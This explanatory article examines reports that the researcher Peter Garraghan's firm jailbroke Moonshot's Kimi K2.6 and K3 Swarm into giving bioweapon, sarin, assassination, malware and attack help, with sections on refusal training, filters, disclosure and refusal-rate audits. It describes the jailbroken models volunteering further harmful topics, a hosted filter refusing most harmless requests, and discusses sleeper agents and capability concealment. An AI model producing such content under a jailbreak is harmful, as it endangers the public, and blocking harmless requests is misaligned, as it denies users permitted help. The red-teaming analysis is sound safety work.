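# The harmful content Peter Garraghan ("Garrigan" on Fox News) reported from Moonshot's Kimi models

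## Who tested Kimi, and what is a jailbreak?

On 1 October 2026, Fox News's *Chinese AI model investigated after researcher says it provided instructions for bioweapons* reported that the Chinese AI developer Moonshot AI had begun an internal investigation of Kimi, its family of models. A researcher had manipulated Kimi into giving instructions for biological weapons and assassinations, and information on several other kinds of attack.

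Fox gave the researcher's name as Peter Garrigan. He is almost certainly Peter Garraghan, the founder of Mindgard, a British company that tests the security of AI systems. *Chinese AI Kimi gives bioweapons advice after researchers crack its safety limits* (2026), published by the Bangladeshi news site bdnews24 a day before the Fox story, summarised a BBC report. In both accounts, a researcher called Peter gets Kimi to help with biological weapons and assassinations, and Moonshot is reviewing the matter internally and talking to the people who found the problem. Fox did not mention Mindgard, so the identification rests on the matching findings, company and dates. Someone may have misspelled the name after hearing it on television. WFMD (2026), a Maryland radio station, reposted the Fox article under the same headline, and its copy shows that the article was based on a television segment by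 the correspondent Gillian Turner. Fox's page still had "Garrigan" on 4 October, with no correction.

The trade publication IT Brief UK describes Garraghan as Mindgard's founder and chief science officer and as a professor of computer science at Lancaster University. An older Mindgard biography lists him as co-founder, chief executive and chief technology officer, and credits him with more than 60 scientific papers and over €11.6 million in research funding.

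Mindgard has a commercial interest in results like these. It sells tests of AI safeguards, the measures meant to stop a model from giving harmful help. According to IT Brief UK, the company presents its product as a way for customers to replace vendors' claims with independent analysis, and argues that they need such testing continuously. Every well-publicised failure of a developer's safeguards supports that sales pitch. This is a good reason to look carefully at which failures Mindgard chose to publicise and how grave it made them sound. It is a poor reason to think that Mindgard invented anything, since a testing firm with invented results would soon have nothing to sell.

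This work is called red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find and report its weaknesses. A red-teamer may type exactly what a criminal would type, but the two differ in what happens afterwards, particularly in whether the developer hears of the problem in time to act on it. According to bdnews24, Mindgard got its results in July 2026, emailed Moonshot about them on 27 July and published a blog post on 12 September.

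### Moonshot and the versions of Kimi

"Kimi" is the name of both the assistant on Moonshot's website and phone app and the series of models behind it. Fox wrote only "Kimi", but Mindgard reported on Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm, which differ a good deal.

K2.6 is the older of the two models. Moonshot released it on 20 April 2026, according to the company's page *Agent Swarm*, and made it open-weight at the same time. This means anyone can download its trained parameters and run the model on their own computers. Parameters (also called weights) are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model computes its output from an input. In its user guide *How to choose*, Moonshot now recommends K2.6 for quick questions and everyday conversation, and K3 for complex or many-step work.

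Kimi K3 followed on 16 July. In the launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot said the model had 2.8 trillion parameters and was its most capable, but still behind the best American models of the time, Claude Fable 5 and GPT 5.6 Sol. Fortune (2026) reported 2.7 trillion and called K3 the largest open-weight language model then available; DeepSeek V4, from another Chinese developer, had 1.6 trillion.

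At launch, though, people could use K3 only through Moonshot's website, apps and programming interface. This made it a hosted service, meaning that it ran on Moonshot's computers, where the company could filter requests and close accounts. Moonshot promised to publish the weights by 27 July and did, as the software developer Simon Willison (2026) noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. The files come to 1.56 terabytes, and Moonshot recommends running them on 64 or more accelerators, the specialised chips used in AI data centres. Anyone can download the weights, but those able to run them are mostly companies, universities and governments, along with anyone willing to rent the machines.

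K3 Swarm is a feature, Agent Swarm, running on K3, whereas K2.6 and K3 are separate models. An agent is a model that uses tools, such as web search or running code, to carry out a task in several steps. In a repeating loop, the model writes a request to use a tool, ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input, and the model computes its next step from the longer input. Moonshot AI's *Kimi overview* describes Kimi as an agent that plans and executes tasks and decides when to search the web.

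Agent Swarm multiplies the loop. One lead agent, the orchestrator, splits a task into parts and hands them to as many as 300 sub-agents, which work at the same time and send back their main conclusions. A single task can involve more than 4,000 uses of a tool. In one of Moonshot's own examples, 300 sub-agents searched for the top three creators in each of 100 YouTube niches and filled in a table with their subscriber counts. Moonshot trains the orchestrator to divide up work well and leaves the sub-agents as they are. The feature dates from January 2026 and an earlier model, K2.5; it received a major upgrade with K2.6 and now runs on K3, which is where the name K3 Swarm comes from. (The user guide calls the same thing "K3 Cluster".)

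K3 Swarm runs K3 in one particular arrangement, in which an agent with extra training directs many helpers. A finding about K3 Swarm is good evidence that K3's own refusals can fail, but it does not show that K3 would have failed in the same way or as easily in an ordinary chat. Mindgard's July tests also do not cover K3.1 Pro, a newer model that Moonshot now lists in its developer documentation, *Model Configuration*.

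### How a model learns to refuse

A language model processes text in short pieces called tokens. It computes a probability for each possible next token from the whole conversation so far. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The model produces a refusal the same way it produces a recipe or a poem, as a series of tokens that were probable at that point.

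Developers use training to make refusals likely. They first adjust the model's parameters until it predicts the next token well across a very large body of text. After this stage, the model has no particular tendency to refuse requests. Next, they train it on example conversations that show how an assistant should behave, including some in which the assistant declines a harmful request. Usually they then add reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many replies, human raters or another model score them, and training makes the kinds of replies that scored well more likely. If refusing harmful requests earns high scores, the model becomes likely to refuse them.

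This training makes refusal a tendency spread through the same parameters that hold everything else the model has learned. The model has no separate list of forbidden subjects that it must check before answering, and the training usually doesn't remove the underlying information.

Suppose a bookshop trains a chatbot on all the detective novels it sells, and then trains it not to give away the endings. A customer asks who committed the murder in a certain book, and the chatbot politely refuses to say. The murderer's name is still in its parameters, because it needs the plots to recommend books sensibly. Later, another customer asks the question in a way the shop hadn't foreseen, and the chatbot answers. Nobody has broken into the shop's computers or altered the chatbot, and it still refuses the next customer who asks the plain question.

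The second customer's message is a jailbreak, an input written to make a model ignore its safeguards. Training pushes the probability of a refusal close to 1 for the harmful requests in the training examples. The developer hopes that it will also be close to 1 for every other input that asks for the same things, but training doesn't guarantee this. A jailbreak asks for the same forbidden answer in a form that the model is unlikely to refuse. It can work on a model that nobody has tampered with, because it changes only the input. The model's parameters stay the same, so the jailbreak affects only the conversation that contains it.

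Once developers know of a jailbreak, they can add it to the training examples, which generally stops it and some similar ones from working. But they cannot list every input a person might write, and training the model to refuse everything that looks doubtful would block legitimate requests too. If the bookshop trained its chatbot to reject any question about a plot, the chatbot could no longer tell a parent whether a story is too grim for a ten-year-old. Blanket refusal does more harm with dangerous subjects, because nurses need to ask about poisons and people who defend computer networks need to ask about malware. A developer who wants to serve them has to train the model to distinguish between requests that can look very similar, and some harmful ones will get through.

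Jailbreaks also work on models other than Kimi, including those from developers outside China. Garraghan told Fox that the problem is "a fundamental flaw in the technology", according to WFMD's reprint. In *Safeguards in 2025+* (2025), a talk on his work at the UK AI Safety Institute, Xander Davies also treated jailbreaking as a continuing problem for closed models, whose developers don't release the weights. "Fundamental" may be too strong if it suggests that nothing helps. Davies's team was working on making such models harder to misuse, and much of what developers can do about misuse happens outside the model.

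### The safeguards around a hosted model

On a hosted service, every request and answer passes through the developer's computers, so the developer can step in at several points. A second, usually smaller model can score each message for signs of a harmful request before the main model receives it. Another can check the answer before the user sees it. In the bookshop, this would be an assistant who has a list of murderers' names and stops any reply containing one, but knows nothing about how customers phrase their questions. Checking the answer can catch a successful jailbreak because it doesn't depend on recognising the trick in the request.

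Other safeguards apply to users rather than messages. A developer can ask users to prove who they are, look for worrying patterns across an account's history, and suspend the account. Agents also have permissions, which determine which tools the model may use, whether the code it writes can reach the internet, and which steps need a person's approval. None of these safeguards is certain to work. Filters block some harmless messages and miss some harmful ones, and someone with a suspended account can try to open another. But an attacker has to get past every safeguard in place, and each failed attempt gives the developer a chance to notice.

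Almost all of this disappears when someone downloads an open-weight model and runs it on their own machines. The model keeps its trained refusals, but the filters, account checks and permissions are gone unless the new operator sets up replacements. The operator can also keep training the model however they like, and the developer can't recall a copy. A CBS News explainer from October 2026 raised this concern in its headline, *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, and bdnews24 reported that some of the experts cited by the BBC made a similar point about Kimi.

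Mindgard most likely tested K3 Swarm through Moonshot's own website or app, so this open-weight problem probably does not explain its K3 Swarm findings. The swarm runs on K3, so Mindgard cannot have tested it before 16 July, and the firm wrote to Moonshot on 27 July, the day the weights were due. On the website and app, K3 Swarm requires a Kimi membership, and Moonshot can filter what goes in and what comes out. If the tests did run there, the jailbreak got past the model's trained refusals, and any filters Moonshot had placed around the model either missed the harmful answers or were not set to stop them. It is less clear how Mindgard ran K2.6, because that model's weights had been public since April.

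## What harmful content did Garraghan say Kimi produced?

Fox listed six kinds of harmful content: help with biological weapons, sarin, assassinations, terrorist attacks, malware and bringing down aircraft. All of it comes from Garraghan, but mostly through reporters' paraphrases, which vary in strength. The table gives the wording of the Fox article, which WFMD reprinted, and of bdnews24's summary of the BBC report.

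| Kind of harm | Fox | BBC report, as bdnews24 summarised it |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | "Instructions" for developing them | "Advice" on making them |
| Sarin | "Information" on creating it | Not mentioned |
| Assassinations | "Instructions" for carrying them out | "Advice" on carrying them out |
| Terrorist attacks | "Information" on planning them with real-time data | Not mentioned |
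| Malware | "Information" on developing it | Not mentioned, apart from a separate warning about cyber-attacks |
| Bringing down aircraft | "Information" on doing so | Not mentioned |

The Daily Mail also covered the story, and Breitbart relayed its account. The Mail quoted Garraghan on "actionable outputs" and named the London Underground as a target. Its coverage of biological weapons differed from that of Fox and the BBC.

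### The six kinds of harm

A biological weapon uses a germ or toxin to harm people, animals or crops. AI developers tend to rank help with these weapons among the worst things their models could provide, because some diseases spread from person to person and an attack could kill people far from where it started. Fox reported that Kimi gave instructions for developing biological weapons, and bdnews24 reported that it gave advice on making them. Neither outlet named a germ or toxin, or said how much of the process Kimi's answers covered.

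According to bdnews24, Anthropic, the American developer of Claude, recently disrupted attempts to use one of its models to help develop biological weapons. Fox put a link to a story about Anthropic and foreign virus experiments in the middle of its Kimi article, which makes the two cases easy to confuse. Anthropic was describing users' attempts to misuse its model, whereas the people who got the reported answers from Kimi were testing it.

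Garraghan told Fox that Kimi could provide information on creating sarin, a man-made nerve agent that disrupts the signals between nerves and muscles and can stop a person breathing within minutes. Sarin doesn't multiply or infect people as a germ does, so one release has a more limited reach, but it can still kill many people in an enclosed space. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo used it on the Tokyo subway in 1995 and killed more than a dozen people. Information on making sarin is worse than a description of what it does to the body, but Garraghan's claim could mean anything from a history book's account of how the cult made it to a procedure that a chemist could follow.

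Assassination and biological weapons are the only subjects in both the Fox and bdnews24 accounts. Neither outlet reported whether the testers had named a real person as an assassination target. This matters because a plan to kill a living politician would put that politician in danger, while an answer about an invented victim might contain little that isn't in a thriller.

According to Fox, Kimi gave information on planning terrorist attacks "using real-time data". A model's parameters hold only what it learned in training, so current information has to come from elsewhere, usually through a tool such as web search. If Fox's description is accurate, Kimi either looked up current information or received it from the testers, then fitted it to a plan. Fox did not specify the data, and the phrase could mean anything from that morning's news to a live feed. The Daily Mail mentioned the London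 Underground, which is more specific about a target than anything in the Fox article.

Malware is software written to damage, steal from or take control of computers. Fox reported that Kimi could provide information on developing it, but not what kind of malware or whether Kimi wrote any code. How serious the finding is depends on those details, since some requests about malware are legitimate.

Independent testers have at least published something close to this claim. On 23 July, two government bodies that test AI models, Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They gave K3 recent flaws in part of the Chrome browser and asked it to write programs that exploit them. They also asked it to attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines. K3's safeguards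 did not stop it from attempting either task, and it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in the network attack.

An exploit gives an attacker a way into a computer, and malware is what the attacker may run once inside. A model that will write exploits would probably help with malware too, so the government tests make Garraghan's claim more believable, but they don't confirm it. UK AISI and CAISI didn't mention using a jailbreak. If they didn't need one, K3 may help with some kinds of hacking without it, which would make a jailbroken Kimi discussing malware the least surprising item on the list. Their tests covered only K3 and aren't evidence about the other five subjects.

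The claim about aircraft is the vaguest. Fox wrote of "taking down aircraft" without specifying the type of aircraft or the method. The word covers both passenger jets and small drones. Most readers will picture a jet, and an attack on one could kill hundreds of people, but airports and prisons have lawful reasons to ask how to stop drones. Garraghan presumably meant something worse than that, since he gave this as an example of a dangerous answer.

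### Information, advice and instructions

The reporters' words imply very different amounts of help. Suppose someone asks a chatbot about building a canoe. It could give information, such as that some builders bend thin strips of wood over a frame; advice, such as starting with a kit; or instructions, with the parts, their dimensions and the order in which to join them. Only the instructions would let a beginner start work, and even they wouldn't guarantee a watertight canoe.

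Fox used "instructions" for biological weapons and assassinations and "information" for the other four subjects. This difference is only weak evidence that Kimi gave fuller answers on the first two. The article condenses a television segment into a few short paragraphs, and a reporter may have changed the word only to avoid repeating it. Fox also attributed the instructions to Turner's report of what the researcher had found, and the information to what Garraghan told the channel. The article quotes Garraghan directly about the answers only once, when he called what Mindgard found "quite damaging and worrying", without distinguishing between the subjects.

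*Kitajska umetna inteligenca dala navodila za izdelavo biološkega orožja* (2026), from the Slovenian computing magazine Monitor, came out on the same day as the bdnews24 article and makes the same main points about the same two models. But Monitor wrote that the models gave detailed instructions, while bdnews24 wrote that they gave advice. Monitor's headline also states as fact that Chinese AI gave instructions for making a biological weapon, while Fox's headline attributes this to a researcher.

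These articles all go back to the same tests by the same company, so a second article adds no evidence, even if its wording is stronger.

The phrase "actionable outputs", quoted in the Daily Mail, is Garraghan's own. It presumably means answers that a reader could act on, which would make them closer to instructions than to information. But this is Garraghan's judgement of tests his own company ran, and neither Fox nor bdnews24 reported any check on whether the answers would have worked.

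### The topics Kimi raised itself

Kimi may have produced some of the harmful content without being asked for it. bdnews24 reported that the jailbroken models went beyond their prompts. Garraghan said Kimi would "freely offer up recommendations about other topics that are also nefarious", and became "inventive and creative" in doing so. Monitor also reported that both models suggested further dangerous content unprompted.

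The ordinary working of a chatbot is enough to explain this, even though it sounds as though the jailbreak released something malicious in the model. After a successful jailbreak, the conversation contains at least one harmful answer. The model computes its next token from that conversation, so more text of the same kind becomes a probable way to continue. Many chatbots also learn in training to end answers by offering something related. In the bookshop, a customer who has tricked the chatbot into naming one murderer might next see an offer to reveal who did it in the sequel, because the chatbot is still trained to be helpful and the conversation now includes giving away endings.

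The habit makes a jailbroken model more dangerous in one respect, because the user no longer has to know what to ask for. It also makes harmful exchanges harder to filter. The bookshop's customer can accept the offer by typing "yes", and a filter that reads only the customer's latest message won't flag that. To catch the exchange, the filter has to read the earlier conversation or check the chatbot's answer.

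It also makes Fox's list harder to interpret, because Fox did not separate the subjects that Mindgard's testers raised from any that Kimi raised itself. A model that helps with malware when a tester asks has failed to refuse a harmful request. Offering to talk about malware at the end of an answer on another subject is also a failure, but the offer may be a single line with no usable content. A news report could list malware as a subject on which Kimi "could be manipulated" to help in either case.

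### Did Kimi give instructions for biological weapons?

The accounts disagree about biological weapons, the gravest subject on the list. In the Fox and BBC accounts, researchers manipulated Kimi into helping with them. In the Daily Mail's account, as relayed by Breitbart, AI-designed biological weapons are among the topics the model offered but not in the quoted list of outputs.

The Mail's account also describes a slightly different harm, because a weapon designed by AI would presumably involve something new, while someone can make a biological weapon by copying an existing one. A model could offer to discuss such a design without being able to produce one.

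Mindgard's testers may have asked for help with biological weapons and received step-by-step instructions, and the Mail may have left this out. Or Kimi may have proposed the subject in a line or two and the testers took it no further, in which case "instructions" would be a serious exaggeration. Or Kimi may have proposed the subject and then written the instructions when the testers accepted. This would reconcile all the accounts, since the Mail's would describe how the subject came up and the others what followed. It fits bdnews24's account less well, because Garraghan's remark there is about "other topics" that Kimi offered, which suggests that biological weapons were already part of the conversation.

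The absence of the biological weapon instructions from the Mail's list is only weak evidence that they never existed. Newspapers shorten quotations, and Garraghan may have preferred to say little about his most dangerous result. But a company that had obtained such instructions would usually list them first among its findings, and a newspaper would be unlikely to cut them.

Kimi probably produced something that Mindgard regarded as help with biological weapons. The BBC and Fox both reported it that way, and Fox had spoken to Garraghan. But neither the two phrases bdnews24 quoted from him nor anything Fox quoted mentions biological weapons, so the claim that Kimi gave "instructions" for them relies on the reporters' wording.

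The published accounts don't show how detailed Kimi's help was. Neither Fox nor bdnews24 printed the answers. Doing so would have been irresponsible, because working instructions would be just as dangerous in a newspaper. Specialists at a government testing body could read the conversations and report how detailed they were, whether Mindgard had asked for the material, and which parts are already available in libraries. Neither outlet mentioned such a review.

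### Which model produced which answer?

bdnews24 named both K2.6 and K3 Swarm, while Fox gave no version. The only hint of one is in the file name of the picture above the Fox article, which includes "kimi-k3". A picture editor may well have picked an image of Moonshot's best-known recent model, so the file name is no guide to what Mindgard tested.

None of these reports specifies which model gave which answer. According to bdnews24, researchers manipulated two Kimi models into giving advice on biological weapons and assassinations. That most naturally means both models helped with both subjects, but it could also mean that K2.6 helped with one and K3 Swarm with the other. Fox's report, the source for the claims about sarin, malware, aircraft and terrorism, gives even less indication of which model was responsible. Based on the published accounts, K2.6 could have produced most of the content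 listed.

K3 Swarm may have produced the real-time data, since its many sub-agents are well suited to searching the web. But K2.6 may also have been able to find current information, because Moonshot describes Kimi in general as an agent that decides when to search. The only finding that bdnews24 tied to a single model was Mindgard's belief that K2.6 could let hackers run code and connect to the internet.

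Knowing which model gave each answer would be useful because the two differ in age, ability and availability. If most of the harmful answers came from K2.6, they are weak evidence of how well Moonshot protected its newer and more capable model in July. If they came from K3 Swarm, the failure was in the company's most capable system at the time, within days of its launch. Headlines about "Kimi" are consistent with either case, so they aren't enough to attribute the whole list to K3.

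### Was Kimi concealing anything?

Fox also wrote that the findings were raising concerns about advanced models "concealing capabilities" or behaving in ways their developers did not intend, but did not say who had these concerns. In the next paragraph, it quoted Garraghan describing a flaw in the technology that his team had also seen in American models. He did not mention concealment in that quote.

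A model conceals a capability if it can do something but performs as if it can't. For example, it might deliberately fail a chemistry test, then solve the same problems when it detects no signs of a test. To show this, a researcher would have to compare the model's performance in the two situations and rule out simpler explanations for the difference. Neither Fox nor bdnews24 described such a comparison by Mindgard.

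A jailbreak shows that a safeguard has failed. A model that refuses to discuss nerve agents may be openly declining a request it could answer. If a jailbreak then gets the answer out, it reveals an ability that the developer had good reason to expect, since any large body of text contains a lot of chemistry.

A careless tester can still mistake a refusal for inability, for example by asking a model for an exploit, getting a refusal and recording that the model cannot write one. The tester then misses the capability because of how they measured it, not because the model deceived them. To avoid this mistake when comparing K3 with closed American models, UK AISI and CAISI tested the American models with the safeguards around them switched off, so that refusals would not lower the scores.

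The words "concealing capabilities" in the Fox article link to an earlier Fox story about a report that Chinese models wrote more vulnerable code for American users, and about fears of "sleeper agents". A sleeper agent is a model that behaves well until a cue in its input triggers a hidden behaviour, so it might harm a user who has done nothing unusual. Mindgard's testers, by contrast, were working hard to make Kimi misbehave, and it did what they asked.

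The other half of Fox's sentence, about models behaving in ways their developers did not intend, fits the case much better. Moonshot had trained Kimi to refuse harmful requests, but Mindgard reported that it could get Kimi to answer them.

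## How did Moonshot respond, and is a high refusal rate an answer?

Mindgard says Moonshot did not reply to its warning for at least five weeks, and got in touch only after the BBC asked for comment. Vallance (2026) reported the story for the BBC in *Chinese AI tool told researchers how to make bioweapons*, and Albanian Daily News' *Chinese AI tool Told Researchers How to Make Bioweapons* (2026) is a full copy of that report.

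| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July | Mindgard finds that it can jailbreak K2.6 and K3 Swarm |
| 27 July | Mindgard emails Moonshot; K3's weights are due the same day |
| About 3 August | Mindgard follows up |
| 12 September | Mindgard publishes a blog post |
| September | The BBC asks Moonshot for comment, and Moonshot then contacts Mindgard |
| 29 September | The BBC publishes its report |
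| 1 October | Fox runs its television segment and article |

The date of the first email matters because K3's weights were released the same day, 27 July, according to Ajay Agarwal of Anzen Research, a group that audits AI models (Agarwal (2026), in *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*). Even if someone at Moonshot had read the email at once, the company would have had a few hours at most to decide whether to hold the weights back. After that it could change its own hosted service but not the copies people had downloaded. Mindgard could hardly have written much sooner about K3 Swarm, since K3 had been out for only eleven days. The timing made little difference for K2.6, whose weights were already public.

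Mindgard says Moonshot stayed silent, and the BBC report includes no explanation from Moonshot. An email from an unfamiliar company can easily go astray or reach someone who doesn't know what to do with it. Agarwal also asked Moonshot on 6 August for its response to the audit, and had not received one when the audit came out on 10 August. Four days is a short time to answer an audit, so this is only slight evidence that Moonshot was slow to deal with outside researchers.

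### Should Mindgard have published?

Garraghan defended going public by saying that Mindgard had told the developer and was not revealing the key details of how the jailbreak worked. The timeline also supports the decision, since Moonshot apparently did not reply to two private messages but did reply to a journalist. This is a stronger argument for going to the press than for publishing the blog post, however, because Mindgard itself linked Moonshot's reply to the BBC's approach.

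Publication also helps companies that have built products on Kimi. They can add their own filters or choose another model, but only if they know that the trained refusals can fail.

The argument against publishing is that Mindgard drew attention to a weakness Moonshot had probably not fixed. Moonshot was still asking for more details in September, which suggests that it could not yet reproduce the jailbreak. Anyone who read the blog post or the news learned that a working jailbreak existed for two named models, and that alone may persuade some people to look for one. The BBC report quotes nobody making this objection, but it is familiar in computer security.

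Security researchers usually report a flaw to the maker privately, set a deadline, and publish when it passes, whether or not there is a fix. Google's Project Zero has traditionally allowed 90 days, and the CERT Coordination Center, an American body that handles reports of software flaws, 45. Mindgard waited 47 days, slightly longer than CERT's deadline but much shorter than Project Zero's. Both deadlines are based on the assumption that the maker can send a fix to everyone who uses the product, which Moonshot could not do for downloaded weights.

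Mindgard had gone public about unfixed weaknesses before. In July, Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) covered a Mindgard jailbreak of Grok, SpaceXAI's chatbot, that still worked for researchers the weekend before. The same month, Mindgard's *Cursor 0day*, subtitled "When Full Disclosure Becomes the Only Protection Left", described a flaw in the AI coding tool Cursor that "nobody seems interested in fixing". Full disclosure means publishing the details of a flaw before the maker has fixed it, so that users can protect themselves.

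Mindgard disclosed that Kimi could be jailbroken but withheld the method, which makes its decision fairly easy to defend. Skilled attackers already assume that most models have jailbreaks, so learning that Kimi has one helps them little. Publishing the method would have been much riskier, particularly for an open-weight model. Mindgard also gained publicity, and it would have had a commercial reason to publish even if the case for doing so had been weaker.

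### What Moonshot said

Moonshot told the BBC that it was conducting an internal review and talking with Mindgard. It welcomed input from third parties "as a key pillar for building better and safer AI". The BBC reported no denial from Moonshot that the jailbreak worked.

The BBC and Fox reports don't mention a deadline for the review, any outside reviewers, or a promise to publish the result. According to WFMD's copy of the Fox story, Moonshot was still investigating and in direct contact with Garraghan on 1 October.

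Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot released K3.1 Pro three weeks later, having cut hacking data from its training. The company evidently took one kind of misuse seriously enough to give up some of the model's ability. But the answers that led to the review also concerned biological weapons and assassinations, so it would be a mistake to treat this change as the result of the review.

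Moonshot's most specific defence was in an email to Mindgard, where it wrote that its own tests of the model had usually found "a high refusal rate for these types of requests". The email also asked Mindgard for more details, so Moonshot may have meant the remark less as a rebuttal than as an explanation of why the finding surprised it. But Moonshot also gave part of the email to the BBC, which made the refusal rate part of its public answer.

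The part of Moonshot's response that the BBC quoted doesn't specify the refusal rate, which model Moonshot had tested, what the requests were, or whether the filters around the model were switched on. "High" could mean 85% or 99.9%. Out of a million harmful requests, a model that refuses 85% would answer 150,000, and one that refuses 99.9% would answer 1,000.

### What does a refusal rate measure?

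To measure a refusal rate, a tester gives a model a set of harmful requests and counts how many it declines. If the model declines 950 out of 1,000 requests, its refusal rate is 95%. In the simplest version of the test, each request asks directly for something harmful.

To measure a jailbreak, a tester puts each of the same 1,000 requests into the form the jailbreak requires and counts the harmful answers. The model receives different inputs, so its score on the direct requests doesn't determine its score on this test.

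In a later test, Kimi K3.1 Pro complied with 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, but gave harmful help on up to 99.4% of requests under a bypass. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) ran the test for the AI safety organisation FAR.AI and reported it in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*.

For 1,000 requests, that is 3 harmful answers without the bypass and up to 994 with it, though the bypass did less well in some of the tests. A developer who ran only the direct requests could therefore truthfully report a refusal rate of about 99.7%, even if a red-teamer who ran only the bypass truthfully reported that the safeguards had almost completely failed.

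Moonshot and Mindgard can both be right. Mindgard used a jailbreak, while Moonshot's evaluations may have consisted mostly of direct requests. In that case, the high refusal rate would be accurate but wouldn't address what Mindgard found.

FAR.AI's figures are for K3.1 Pro, whereas Mindgard tested K3 and K2.6. K3.1 Pro is built on the same base as K3 and differs mainly in its later training, according to Maier (2026) in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Models learn to refuse during later training, so K3 could have done better or worse on both halves of the test. K2.6 is less closely related to K3.1 Pro than K3 is. FAR.AI's bypass may also differ from Mindgard's jailbreak, which the BBC described only as a series of complex instructions.

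A high refusal rate on direct requests is still useful because it stops people who ask on impulse or won't work to get harmful help. It does much less against the few who will. Suppose 1,000 people each make one harmful request to a model with FAR.AI's two figures, and 10 of them know the bypass. The 990 who ask directly get about 3 harmful answers between them, and the other 10 get about 10. The model has refused almost 99% of the requests, but about three quarters of the harmful answers have gone to the 10 people who made the effort to find a bypass, and they are probably the ones to worry about most.

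### Refusals vary by subject

An overall refusal rate can also hide a subject on which the model hardly ever refuses. For K3, that subject seems to have been hacking. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that K3 helped with hacking "without pushback" in July's government tests.

An evaluation might contain 1,000 harmful requests, 900 about weapons and 100 about hacking. A model that refused 99% of the weapons requests but helped with every hacking request would refuse 891 in all, or about 89%. That overall rate wouldn't show how much the model's refusals depended on the subject.

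Moonshot's phrase "these types of requests" presumably refers to the subjects Mindgard had raised. If those subjects included malware, the company's figure would not mean much unless it reported malware separately.

Even for biological weapons, the published results for Kimi don't agree. *BioRT Bench* (2026), a paper from an April hackathon, found that Kimi refused fewer than 5% of direct requests for help with biological misuse. This result deserves little weight, because a hackathon leaves little time for checking and it is unclear which version of Kimi was tested. The low rate could reflect an older model, differently worded requests, or a definition of refusal that excludes vague and evasive answers. Any of these would change the rate, so a developer that cites a refusal rate needs to publish the test with it.

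### An audit of K3 with and without its filter

Agarwal's audit is more useful here because it measured K3's refusals in two settings. In the first, requests went to Moonshot's own computers through OpenRouter, a service that relays them to many developers' models. Moonshot's filter was active, and the model's reasoning mode was on, so it wrote out its working before answering. In the second, another company, Together, ran the weights Moonshot had published, with no filter and with reasoning off.

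For the refusal test, Agarwal used XSTest, a set of harmless and unsafe requests. The harmless ones sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. A well-trained model should answer these and decline the unsafe ones.

| Setting | Harmless requests refused | Unsafe requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's hosted model, with filter and reasoning | 70% | 98% |
| Downloaded weights, without filter or reasoning | 4% | 86.5% |

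At these rates, the hosted model would answer 20 of every 1,000 unsafe requests and the downloaded one would answer 135. Moonshot could reasonably call either refusal rate high, even though the downloaded model would answer nearly seven times as many.

The hosted model scored better, but it also rejected most of the harmless requests, usually by returning nothing. It returned nothing for 93% of the questions in a multiple-choice test of biology knowledge, too. Agarwal attributes the blank replies to Moonshot's filter, which is plausible because a model that declines a request normally does so in words. A system that blocked every message would have a perfect refusal rate but be useless, so the refusal rate for unsafe requests means little without the rate for harmless ones.

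The filter may not explain the whole gap, however, because Agarwal changed the reasoning mode at the same time. A model that writes out its reasoning has more chance to detect a harmful request before it answers. To separate the two effects, someone would have to run the downloaded weights with reasoning on and compare the result with both of Agarwal's.

The audit has one named author, from a little-known group, and some visible faults. The reported refusal rate of 86.5% is impossible for the 250 unsafe requests listed in the methods section, because 216 refusals would be 86.4% and 217 would be 86.8%. An appendix gives different figures for the same test, about 44% for unsafe requests and 98% for safe ones, without explanation. The "Limitations" section is empty. Agarwal did publish logs of the tests, so other people can look for the mistakes.

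The audit is reasonable evidence that Moonshot had a filter on at least one route to K3 in early August and that the filter blocked a great deal, but it is weak evidence for the exact percentages. It also can't show whether the same filter was running on Moonshot's website and app when Mindgard did its tests in July.

Agarwal also tested K3 on a fixed set of adversarial prompts. K3 did well, scoring 0.048 on a scale from 0 to 1 where lower is safer. But each test in the audit was a single message, and the model had no tools. Mindgard used a series of instructions, and one of its two targets was a swarm of agents. K3 could resist every prompt on a fixed list and still produce harmful content for someone who keeps changing the approach until one works.

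### How often did Mindgard's jailbreak work?

Mindgard's side also lacks a number, since none of the press reports gives a success rate for its jailbreak. Garraghan told the BBC, "Once the jailbreak works it will talk about any topic," but that doesn't tell us how many attempts it took. The headlines would have been the same whether it took one attempt or 500.

A jailbreak that works every time can be passed on to people with no skill, whereas one that works rarely, and only after hours of adjustment, limits the danger to people with patience and some expertise. The BBC noted that jailbreaks can take a lot of time and determination, but did not say how much this one had needed.

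FAR.AI has tried to measure that effort in money. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four leading models reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Kimi was not among them. The costs differed more than a hundredfold. For the two most secure models, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak (one that works across many different requests) costing less than an estimated $14,000. Garraghan's "any topic" suggests that Mindgard's jailbreak was universal or close to it, so a similar estimate for Kimi would be more informative about its safeguards than either company's statement.

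Refusal rates can also make safeguards look weaker than they are, because they leave out what happens after the answer. During the K3 audit, Agarwal also sent biology questions to OpenAI's models. The models answered as usual, but within days OpenAI revoked Agarwal's access key for prohibited biological use. Those answers would still count as failures in a refusal rate.

Moonshot may have similar checks, but the press reports don't mention whether it noticed Mindgard's testers in July. If the testers used Moonshot's hosted service, the company may still have records of their conversations. Once Mindgard has explained the testers' method, Moonshot could search its records of other customers' conversations for the same method. It has no records of conversations with copies of K2.6 or K3 that people run on their own machines.

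## Would the answers have worked?

Nobody has shown that the answers would have worked. According to the BBC report that Albanian Daily News reprinted, Mindgard "has not proven" whether Kimi's answers on dangerous subjects would work. Mindgard argued that the safeguards should have stopped Kimi from discussing those subjects at all.

The headlines about Kimi treat three claims as one: that it discussed a subject, that its answer was accurate, and that the answer would help someone do harm. But an answer about a weapon may be nonsense, or accurate but no more useful than a library book.

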